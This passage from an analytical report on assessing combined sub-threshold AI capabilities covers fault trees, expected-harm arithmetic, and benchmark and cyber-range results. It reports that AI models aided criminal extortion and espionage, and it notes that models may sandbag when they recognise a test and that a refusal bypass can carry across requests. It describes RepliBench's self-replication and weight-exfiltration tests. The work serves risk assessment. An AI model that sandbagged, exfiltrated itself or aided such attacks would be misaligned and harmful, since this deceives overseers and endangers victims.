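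They also propose a "bottleneck analysis", in which the assessor imagines one aspect of the system at its highest plausible level, holds the others fixed, and looks for harms that become possible. This is roughly the reverse of the removal test. It could be useful for joint criteria as long as the assessor holds the other abilities at their actual, moderate levels, because treating the rest of the system as harmless would amount to testing one domain at a time.

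Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their procedure. Engineers can break a power grid into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can do this with a neural network, and an AI system may find routes to harm that are in no diagram. This second problem is probably less serious when humans plan the attack, although they can ask the model for ideas too. Estimates for events that have never happened are subjective and hard to validate, and assessors may focus too much on the workbook's examples. A thorough assessment also takes a lot of time and expertise, and the shallower versions leave out the interaction matrix, the part that matters most for a joint criterion. The workbook was an early version in initial user testing when they described it.

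The name given to a pathway model's starting point can hide a combination of capabilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of risk, and adopts a definition under which a source of risk can act "alone or in combination". For weapons, however, the hazard at the start of the path is a model with CBRN capabilities. Chin lists other sources of risk beside the main hazard, so an analyst can add a second capability there, but has to think of it. It helps to remember that risk categories overlap, as Raman and colleagues observe of their own.

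### Whether attackers really combine abilities

A fault tree is an analyst's theory of how an attack would go, but real attackers do use one model for several kinds of work. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks, produced malware and sorted the stolen files. It also did work that cyber evaluations don't normally include, such as analysing the victims' finances to set the ransom and writing notes designed to put psychological pressure on each victim. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

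Extortion needs both something valuable to threaten the victim with and a threat that the victim takes seriously, so intrusion and persuasion are complements here. But the model's persuasive writing would probably fail the removal test, since criminals wrote effective ransom notes long before AI. Anthropic claims only that such attacks would be harder and slower for one person to carry out by hand, not that they would be impossible. The case is good evidence that one model can help with a crime in several ways, but not that the crime needed all of them.

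Anthropic's 2026 successor to that report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cyber cases include very different attackers who used AI throughout their campaigns. A Russian-speaking espionage operation, which Anthropic links to a known state-backed group, used AI to pick targets, run phishing campaigns (which trick people into giving up access), move through networks and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A lone French-speaking hacktivist went after 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and got into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist also built a service for looking up people affiliated with a political movement by name.

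These two had different needs. The espionage operation had its own custom tools, and much of what it gained seems to have been speed, because its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. The hacktivist was doing the work of a team. Anthropic estimates that even a year earlier, campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators. A lone attacker may lack labor as much as knowledge, and an analyst who lists only skills in a fault tree will miss this.

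Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), the 2026 cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and not its more capable Mythos and Fable classes. Attackers evidently don't need a developer's strongest model to get several kinds of help. But Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the models they used can't be described as below one.

These cases support only limited conclusions. They are weak evidence of how common combined use is, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases it had found and sees only what happens on its own services. It judges uplift from an operation's speed, scale and depth, without comparing it to similar attackers who had no AI. Most of the content from the influence campaigns it uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement. This is some evidence against AI as a tool of mass persuasion, but Anthropic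 stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience, and fooling one employee is much easier than persuading the public.

The cyber operations also used familiar methods, such as stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing, and none depended on an entirely new technique. Many attackers prefer the simplest method that works. Somebody who can buy a working password has no reason to combine three moderate abilities to get the same access. In a fault tree, the password is an easy branch under an OR gate. Where such a branch exists, a model that makes a more complex branch possible adds little to the danger. An analyst should look for easy branches before proposing a joint criterion.

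The cyber cases involve theft, extortion, espionage and exposure, which fall far short of the mass casualties that most frameworks address. For harms of that size, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, still treats the event in its title as hypothetical. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. Whoever writes a joint criterion could similarly state in advance what would show that a minimal sufficient set is wrong, such as a successful attack by comparable people without one of the listed abilities.

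## Calculating the effect of partial help at several stages

A fault tree shows which abilities a harm requires, but it treats each one as either present or absent. A model with moderate abilities usually makes a stage more likely to succeed, but not certain. To calculate how this partial help affects the whole attack, an analyst has to assign each stage a probability of success.

### The expected-harm model

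Anterola and colleagues use expected harm as their common measure for misuse. For a single pathway, the formula is:

E = N × P × h

The expected harm per year is E = N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in an average year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when one does, in a fixed unit such as dollars or casualties. To get the harm that AI adds, the analyst subtracts E without the model from E with it for each pathway, then sums the differences. A model can raise any of the three terms, because more people may try, a larger share of attempts may succeed, or each success may do more damage.

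If every stage of the attack has to succeed (an AND gate), P is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here k is the number of stages, and each p is the probability that a stage succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. With this definition, the product is exact even if the stages aren't independent. It can be badly wrong if the analyst instead uses each stage's success rate among all attackers.

A thousand small frauds can have the same expected harm as one disaster. Most of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing. A joint criterion for catastrophes should therefore apply the formula only to pathways where h is large.

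### Why modest gains multiply

Suppose the novices at the industrial plant have a 0.10 chance of deceiving an employee, a 0.20 chance of then getting into the plant's systems, and a 0.30 chance of using that access to cause serious damage. These numbers, like all those for the plant below, are invented. The whole attack has a 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006 chance of succeeding, or six in a thousand. Now suppose the novices have a model that can double their chance of success at a stage.

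| Stages where the model doubles the chance | Probability that the attack succeeds | Compared with no model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 1 |
| Any one | 0.012 | 2 times |
| Any two | 0.024 | 4 times |
| All three | 0.048 | 8 times |

Suppose also that the developer sets its danger threshold at a fivefold rise in expected harm. With 10 attempts a year and 100 casualties per success, expected harm without the model is 6 casualties a year, so the threshold is 30. Help at one stage raises expected harm to 12, and help at two raises it to 24. Only help at all three, which raises it to 48, exceeds the threshold.

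The starting probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so only the multipliers matter. If a model multiplies the chance of success by the same amount at each of three stages, it reaches a fivefold threshold for the whole attack when that amount is about 1.71, the cube root of 5. A model with multipliers between 1.71 and 5 is therefore above the threshold for the whole attack but below it at each stage. If the multipliers are below about 2.24, the square root of 5, testing the stages in pairs wouldn't reveal the problem either. For an attack with five stages, multipliers of 1.38 would be enough to reach the threshold.

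No probability can exceed 1, so if attackers already succeed at a stage 85 percent of the time, help can multiply their success rate by at most 1.18. Help can double the rate only at stages where attackers fail at least half the time. Skilled attackers therefore have less room to improve than novices do.

The eightfold figure could also be too low, since better odds may attract more attackers. If the number of attempts also doubled, expected harm would rise sixteenfold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) says that one could expect more attackers when success is more likely, but leaves this effect out of its calculations.

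### When the combined effect is smaller

When attackers have alternative routes, by contrast, the combined effect of improving both is less than the sum of the separate effects. Suppose attackers can try two routes, each with a 0.2 chance of success, and need only one to work. They fail only if both routes fail, so their chance of success is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. If the model raises the chance on one route to 0.4, the total becomes 0.52, and if it raises both, the total becomes 0.64. Improving one route therefore adds 0.16, while improving both adds 0.28 rather than 0.32.

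The combined effect of helping with both routes is smaller still if trying one rules out the other, for instance because a failed attempt alerts the defenders. The attackers would then pick the better route. Raising one route's chance of success to 0.4 doubles their overall chance, and raising the other to 0.4 as well adds nothing.

The plant's fault tree mixes both structures, because high cyber skill could replace deception and limited cyber skill together. Suppose the novices also have a 0.05 chance of breaking in unaided, which the model doesn't change. Their overall chance is then 0.0207 without the model and 0.0756 with all three doublings, a 3.7-fold increase that stays below the fivefold threshold.

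However, the model adds more danger here than in the original example, raising the probability of success by 0.055 rather than 0.042, because its help in turning access into damage is useful whichever way the group got in. The ratio is smaller only because the attack was already more likely to succeed without the model.

A large ratio can also make a small increase in risk look important. If the original example had a fourth stage, with a 0.001 chance of success and no help from the model, the attack's chance of success would still rise eightfold, but from 6 in a million to 48 in a million. With the same 10 attempts a year and 100 casualties per success, expected harm would rise from 0.006 to 0.048 casualties a year. An analyst should therefore report both the ratio and the absolute increase.

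Anterola and colleagues think biological weapons have something like this structure. The early stages mostly require information, where models already help a lot, while several later ones require materials or hands-on skill. They don't expect this protection to last, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are eroding the later barriers. There may also be several ways around a barrier, in which case a single small probability in the product makes the attack look harder than it is. A very hard stage also leaves the most room for improvement. Raising the chance of completing it from 0.001 to 0.01 would multiply the overall chance of success by ten, even with no help at other stages.

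### When the same attackers succeed at every stage

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all groups are skilled and succeed at each of three stages with probability 0.5, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. A skilled group completes the attack with probability 0.125 and an unskilled one with probability 0.001, so the average is 0.063. An analyst who took the average success rate across all groups at each stage, 0.3, and multiplied the three averages would get 0.027, less than half the true figure.

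The mistake is to ignore how the mix of groups changes from stage to stage. Skilled groups make up half of those who start, but five-sixths of those who pass the first stage and 25 in 26 of those who pass the second. Groups that reach the second stage therefore pass it with probability 0.433, and groups that reach the third pass it with probability 0.485. Multiplying these by the first-stage probability of 0.3 gives the correct overall probability, 0.063.

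Dependence also distorts estimates of what a model adds. Suppose a model doubles the unskilled groups' chances to 0.2 at every stage and does nothing for the skilled ones. Unskilled groups now succeed eight times as often, but the average over all groups rises by only about 6 percent, because skilled groups were responsible for nearly all the successes. Multiplying the stage averages would give a rise of 59 percent, so this method overstates the model's contribution as well as understating the probability of the attack.

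It is safer to calculate expected harm for each kind of attacker separately and then add the results. Anterola and colleagues do something similar for biology by making each stage's probability depend on the type of attacker. Their cyber model doesn't do this, and they acknowledge that it ignores correlation between stages. Murray and colleagues suggest representing a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, as a separate factor that influences several stages.

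Access to the model is another shared cause. A trick that gets past the model's refusals once may work for every later request. If half the novice groups in the original example get past the refusals and receive help at all three stages, while the others receive none, average success rises to 4.5 times its level without help. If each group instead had a separate 50 percent chance of getting help at each stage, average success would rise to only 3.4 times that level.

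### Estimating the probabilities

Real attackers rarely publish their failure rates, so analysts have to estimate them. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have developed a method that combines models' scores on standard tests with expert judgement.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) began with a single stage. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully against a large company. They told the experts that the probability was 25 percent without AI. Then they described five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and asked what the probability would be if each task were the hardest one the group's model could solve. The estimates were 30 to 35 percent for the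 models of early 2025 and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

This spread reflects a real disagreement between the two groups the experts worked in. One group thought that a model capable of the harder exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought the exercises were isolated puzzles that provide little evidence about the messy work of a real attack. For the fourth task, the final estimates in the more worried group were between 55 and 60 percent, while both estimates in the other group were 33 percent. The sample was also tiny, with seven experts answering every question. The researchers excluded two people's answers because they had misunderstood what they were asked.

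Models have since reached the level described in the hypothetical case. Anterola and colleagues report that the best score on Cybench was about 93 percent by July 2026. Better models haven't settled the experts' disagreement, because it was about what the test means.

The full method covers a whole pathway in six steps. Analysts choose a scenario and break it down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the stages, and the damage. They estimate what each quantity would be without AI, mostly from historical data, and choose a test that should indicate how much a model would help with it. Experts then estimate how each quantity changes with the test score, giving a range as well as a best guess. Finally, a computer draws a value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. All the values in one round come from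 the same expert, so the computer never combines an optimist's view of one stage with a pessimist's view of the next.

The researchers also checked whether their expert reviewers were paying attention. They gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons for those three, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the result comes from only one reviewer in one field.

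### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Its worked example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Nine stages of the attack can fail, and each has a most likely success rate between 50 and 90 percent. Multiplying these rates gives a 6.4 percent chance that the whole attack succeeds. With 10 criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year, and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected harm without AI is about $102 million a year.

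In their estimates for the same attack with AI, small gains compound. The researchers collected new estimates for five of the nine stages. With the best models of late 2025, the most likely success rate rose by about 22 percent at one stage and by 10 percent or less at each of the others. When the five changes are multiplied together, the attack's chance of success rises by about 63 percent. For a model that could solve every task in the tests, it roughly doubles. This calculation is rough, because the most likely value of an uncertain quantity usually differs from its average. All five stages belong to the cyber domain, so an ordinary cyber threshold could in principle cover their combined effect.

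Across the nine scenarios, the late-2025 models raised expected harm in seven and lowered it in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to an expectation that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to a quirk in how their estimators expressed uncertainty. None of the four quantities (attackers, attempts, success rate and damage) contributed most in every scenario. An analyst who calculates only the success rate could therefore miss much of what a model contributes.

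Using their own numbers in the formula, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to a worldwide total of about $500 billion in cyber harm. This counts only the additional attempts that AI causes and leaves out any increase in existing attackers' success rate. For ransomware against large companies, for instance, they assume that AI leads to 5,000 more attempts with a success rate of 60 percent, which adds $12 billion. If the success rate of the 50,000 existing attempts also rose from the assumed 50 percent to 60 percent, that would add another $20 billion. The omission matters for joint criteria because partial help at several stages mainly raises the success rate.

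### How uncertain the results are

Errors in the estimates for each stage multiply, just as gains do. Murray and colleagues put the chance of success at 25 to 90 percent for the first stage of the ransomware attack that can fail, and at 20 to 90 percent for the next. If every stage were at the bottom of its range, about 0.1 percent of attacks would succeed, and if every stage were at the top, 43 percent would. Neither extreme is likely if the errors are independent, because they would partly cancel out. But someone who overestimates attackers at one stage may well overestimate them at every stage.

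Ratios avoid some of this uncertainty. When an analyst compares the same attack with and without a model, any quantity that the model doesn't affect cancels out, including a badly estimated number of attackers. But the multipliers remain uncertain. In the malware pilot, the increase from 25 percent to between 40 and 65 percent is a multiplier of 1.6 to 2.6. If a model gave that much help at three stages, the combined multiplier would be between 4 and nearly 18. A fivefold danger line falls inside that range, so reasonable experts could disagree about whether the model crosses it.

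Most of the estimates in the nine cyber models came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Murray and colleagues had play five different cybersecurity experts. They also approached 43 human experts, and the nine who accepted assessed only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. Claude assessed that scenario too. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The simulated and human experts' figures for the rise in total harm could differ more than tenfold. The models also ignore any improvement in defences. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first.

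Even two estimates of the same probability can differ widely. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities for each stage of an attack on a company network and get 0.084. Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 out of 10 attempts at a simulated attack of this kind, which suggests 0.60. Anterola and colleagues leave this sevenfold difference as an open question. One likely reason is that they took their stage estimates from the ransomware model's figures for attackers without AI, so the product is weak evidence of what a capable model can do. The simulation also gives the model a fixed way into the network, while a real attacker would have to find one.

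### Whether the models cross domains

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also argue that analysts should consider capabilities together. They intend their method to cover CBRN weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control, but the models they have published with it cover only cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues model cyber and biology separately, measuring harm in dollars for cyber and casualties for biology. A model of the plant attack would need a single unit of harm. Anterola and colleagues suggest converting between the two units using the value that the US government places on preventing a death in its cost-benefit analyses.

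Some of the nine cyber pathways include work other than hacking, such as deceiving employees with phishing messages or negotiating a ransom. Murray and colleagues had no suitable test of social skills, so they estimated the model's help with this work from its hacking scores. For ransom negotiations they used Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well the attackers could encrypt the victim's files. If a model became much more persuasive without getting better at hacking, these estimates would not change, even though a joint criterion should detect that kind of improvement.

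The same formula can combine capabilities from different domains. In the plant example, a manipulation test could inform the probability of deceiving the employee, a cyber test the probability of getting in, and a test of technical knowledge the probability of causing damage. If each test had five possible scores, an expert would have to make 15 estimates, which is manageable given that each expert on the ransomware scenario had to make 50.

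The work grows quickly if one stage depends on several abilities. For example, a model's technical knowledge might make its messages to an employee more convincing. If all three abilities affected the same stage, an expert would have to consider 125 combinations of scores for that stage alone. Murray and colleagues suggest working out which combinations are likely to increase risk and asking experts only about those. The minimal sufficient sets from a fault tree would be a reasonable place to start.

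## Measuring capabilities separately and as a whole

To apply the expected-harm formula, an analyst has to know how good a model is at each kind of work the attack involves. Developers have many test scores, but 60 percent on a cyber test and 60 percent on a biology test don't represent the same level of ability, let alone danger. Even comparable scores might be a poor guide to what a model can do in a long task that requires several abilities.

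### Why scores from different domains don't compare

The most obvious obstacle is that tests use different units. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied twelve benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) from one public leaderboard. Most give the share of correct answers, one penalises made-up answers, and one uses an Elo rating, the relative scale from chess. Zhu converted every score into standard deviations above or below the average model. This is a common solution, but it only shows how a model compares with other models. A model could be one standard deviation above average in both cyber and manipulation but close to the threshold in one and far from it in the other.

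Many tests are also saturated: the best models get nearly everything right, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. Zhu cites a review that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks saturated. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator of cyber risk for this reason. Saturation can be a problem even for a joint criterion, which concerns moderate abilities, because an easy test can saturate well below the capability threshold. A moderately capable model and one far past the threshold could both score 95 percent on such a test.

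Ratings such as High and Critical are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Suppose an analyst numbers three levels 0, 1 and 2 and adds up a model's ratings in two domains. A model at the middle level in both domains then gets the same total as a model at the top level in one and the bottom level in the other. If the analyst numbers the levels 0, 1 and 4 instead, which is equally consistent with the ratings, the second model's total is twice the first's.

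Finally, a test may not measure the ability it is named after. Zhu cites another review, which covered 445 benchmarks. Only 53 percent of them came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure, and 16 percent included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

### Four possible common scales

One option is to compare the model with human experts in each field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does something like this for cyber. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI sorts its short, self-contained tasks into four levels, from those a technically minded novice could do to those that typically need ten or more years of experience. A similar scale for biology or persuasion would let a developer define "moderate" as, say, the level of somebody with a few years in the field. But a few years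 of experience in one field may be far more dangerous than in another. A model with expert-level scores also may not help a novice much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models already outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, yet the novices in its trial gained little from having such models.

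Another option is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This measure has the same unit in every domain, and METR produces similar estimates for software engineering. However, AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), because without a limit the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their task length.

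Task length also suits some abilities much better than others. It is a reasonable measure of a long intrusion, but a skilled person might take only ten minutes to write the message that deceives an employee at the plant. Task length would therefore understate the danger of a model that can write such a message.

Uplift is better suited to a joint criterion. It is a ratio without units, so an analyst can use it directly in the calculation for a whole pathway. Its main drawbacks are cost and imprecision, because measuring it properly takes a controlled trial with human participants. Uplift also depends on who the participants are. A model that gives novices a twofold gain is different from one that gives professionals the same gain, so a joint criterion that combined uplift figures from several domains would have to use the same kind of attacker throughout.

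Anterola and colleagues prefer to measure risk by expected harm, which makes any two risks comparable in principle. In practice, they chose illustrative values for all the parameters of their cyber model, and they found the evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical limit. Expected harm is also hard to use in joint criteria because it is a property of a pathway to harm rather than of an ability. An analyst who scored each domain separately on this scale would give deception a score near zero, even though deception plays a part in the attack on the plant.

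The most defensible approach is probably to measure uplift at each stage and express the result for the whole pathway as expected harm. Most domains have no uplift trials, so expert comparisons and task lengths can inform estimates of uplift there, but they shouldn't go into the calculation directly.

### How far capabilities rise together

How common models with several moderate abilities are depends on how closely those abilities are related. Researchers study this with factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. They use it to look through many models' scores on many tests for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations between the scores. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, a single factor will account for most of the variation.

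Recent studies have mostly found that a single factor accounts for much of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Zhu's main sample was 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot, some of them the same model at different effort settings. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of all the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used a different dataset and found a figure of almost 70 percent, although up to three factors were distinguishable from random noise.

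These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some are shares of all the variation and others are shares of only the variation the tests have in common. The first two results also aren't independent, since both came from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis. But older studies of other data had similar results. Zhu cites work from 2024 on 591 models and twelve tests, in which the average correlation was 0.73.

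Part of the pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. Release dates accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the sample was too small to estimate the size of the fall reliably. Models released at the same time therefore probably differ more in their strengths and weaknesses than the headline figures suggest.

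The pattern also has exceptions. *DEPART* (2026) examined how models perform in different languages. On tests of language understanding, a model's general strength accounted for two-thirds of the variation. On reasoning tests, a model's score on a particular benchmark typically differed by about 12 percentage points from what its overall strength would predict, whereas models' overall averages differed by only about 6. A model's abilities can also be uneven within a single risk domain. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, while its lead at finding vulnerabilities was less clear.

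Suppose a model scores in the middle third of all models on one test. If scores on different tests were unrelated, the chance that it also scored in the middle third on two others would be one in nine, or 11 percent. With correlations of about 0.8, and assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the chance is roughly 28 percent. Moderate ability at everything is therefore common, and a joint criterion would apply to an ordinary kind of model rather than a rare one.

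However, a model in the middle of the field isn't necessarily moderate in relation to the thresholds. Developers set each threshold by the danger in its domain, so progress that takes a model past one may leave it well short of another. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol is at the top level for cyber but one level lower for biology. The factor studies also use mainly academic, coding and professional tasks. None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks measures manipulation or help with weapons, so assuming that these abilities rise with the rest is an extrapolation.

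### A general index or a compute limit

If most abilities rise together, a developer could set a joint criterion on one general score instead of on separate domains. Zhu's results give some idea of how well this might work. Zhu hid the results of one professional benchmark at a time, then predicted them from each model's average on the other eleven. The average accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and using three factors instead raised this only to 81 percent. Predictions from the average were still typically off by nearly half a standard deviation, and a difference that size could easily separate a model that can deceive an employee from one that can't.

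Developers already use general scores in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a "relative capability assessment", in which a developer compares a new model with an earlier one that it has already judged safe. If the new model is broadly weaker, the developer can conclude that its risk is acceptable without testing it exhaustively in each high-risk domain. This covers combinations too, because a model that is worse at everything should also be worse at combining its abilities. But if the developer judged the earlier model safe only because it crossed no separate threshold, it has not checked whether that model's capabilities are dangerous in combination, and the comparison leaves the same gap for every weaker model. The Forum also advises asking domain experts to look for models that match their predecessors on general tests but have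 improved in a narrow area relevant to risk.

A limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, would be cruder still. It has some basis, since Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for a model's size. But in the 2024 study of 591 models, the general factor correlated at only about 0.6 with the number of parameters, so size accounted for a little over a third of the variation. In Zhu's data, knowing a model's training compute added little to knowing its release date. That would happen if developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of compute, in which case a fixed limit would let through more capable models every year.

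A training limit also does not cover the computing power that people spend when they use the model. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 percent on a simulated network attack when the model's token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off.

Both measures work better as filters than as triggers. A developer could use a general index to decide which models to test for combined abilities, with a threshold low enough to miss few dangerous models. If that threshold were the only criterion, it would also flag many harmless models that are good at mathematics or long documents.

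### When several results are close to the limit

Every test has some chance of placing a model below a threshold that it has actually reached. Suppose that a model scores just under the threshold in three domains, and that each result leaves a 10 percent chance that the model has crossed. If the three errors are independent, the chance that all three results are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance that the model has crossed at least one threshold is about 27 percent. A committee that reviewed each chapter of a safety report separately might accept a 10 percent risk three times without noticing that the combined risk is 27 percent.

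The 10 percent figure only makes sense for near misses. If a model is well short of all three thresholds, the chance of error might be 1 percent for each, which gives about 3 percent overall.

The errors will often be correlated, because developers tend to test different domains in similar ways. Scores will fall in every domain if the token limit is too low, the software makes poor use of the model's abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test. AISI acknowledges that its token limit and simple software lead it to underestimate what models can do.

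In an intermediate case, there is a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw hides a crossing in all three domains. Each test also has its own independent chance of error, which brings its total chance of error to 10 percent. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

| Source of the errors | At least one missed crossing | All three missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent flaws | 27 percent | 0.1 percent |
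| Partly shared flaws | 19 percent | 5 percent |
| One flaw shared by all the tests | 10 percent | 10 percent |

Shared flaws in the tests lower the chance that the developer misses at least one crossed threshold, but greatly raise the chance that it misses all of them. The higher chance of missing all of them may matter more for combined harm, because a model that has crossed three thresholds undetected is far more dangerous than a model that has crossed one. A developer can reduce this risk by varying its methods, for instance by having a different team test each domain with different software. Repeating the same tests would not help, because the repeats would have the same flaw.

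This calculation supports using safety margins and considering near misses together. It doesn't show that sub-threshold abilities are dangerous in combination, because the 27 percent is the chance that one of the abilities has in fact reached its threshold.

### Whether good parts make a good whole

Even with accurate and comparable scores for each ability, an analyst would still have to ask whether a model can combine them. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in April 2025, shows the problem. It concerns whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there without permission, and it divides this into four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing copies elsewhere, and keeping those copies running. AISI tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better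 than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions.

The researchers nevertheless concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating itself. The models could do many of the parts but struggled with others, such as passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Allowing ten attempts also raised their success rates. If attempts are independent, a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten corresponds to a chance of less than 7 percent on each attempt. A model that had to get through several such stages in a row, with one try at each, would almost always fail. RepliBench can't measure how often, because it tests the parts separately.

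An end-to-end evaluation avoids this problem by testing a whole multi-stage task. The best-documented examples are AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) described the range and the first results, and AISI has since used it to test newer models.

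Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73 percent of isolated expert-level tasks. On the range, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, but it completed all 32 in only 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10, but both models succeeded almost every time on AISI's six longest isolated tasks.

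Some gap of this kind follows from arithmetic. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time would complete 32 steps in a row only 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the figure is 19 percent, and at 99 percent it is 72 percent.

But arithmetic explains only part of the results. A few especially hard steps also seem to stop most attempts, which an average score across all the steps would hide. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about two attempts in ten, but Opus 4.6 finished none. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, since Anterola and colleagues point out that 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

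AISI's tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, compare parts and whole more directly. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the isolated tasks, at every level of difficulty. But on The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps, then stalled and did only about as well as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the isolated tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on The Last Ones.

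AISI treats the comparison as weaker evidence than the scores on the isolated tasks, because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The difference would matter for misuse, because a person could remind a model what to do next if it lost track of its plan, but the group at the plant couldn't supply a cyber skill that its members don't have.

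Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment, so it is the closest of these tests to the plant example. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computer network that came first. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. When a model fails at an early stage of an end-to-end test, the test doesn't show how it would have done at later stages. A developer that ran only end-to-end tests could therefore miss that a model would be very useful to attackers already past the early stages, even if it were useless to those who need help from the beginning.

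### The newest range results

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results.

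Not every part score would have made so abrupt a change easy to predict. In September, the security company Irregular had tested two of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported evasion scores of 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's other results did point toward the change, since they showed a sharp rise in overall cyber capability. But Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This may be consistent with AISI's result, because neither evaluator's target represents every well-defended network, but it shows how much a conclusion about combined capabilities can depend on the target the evaluator builds.

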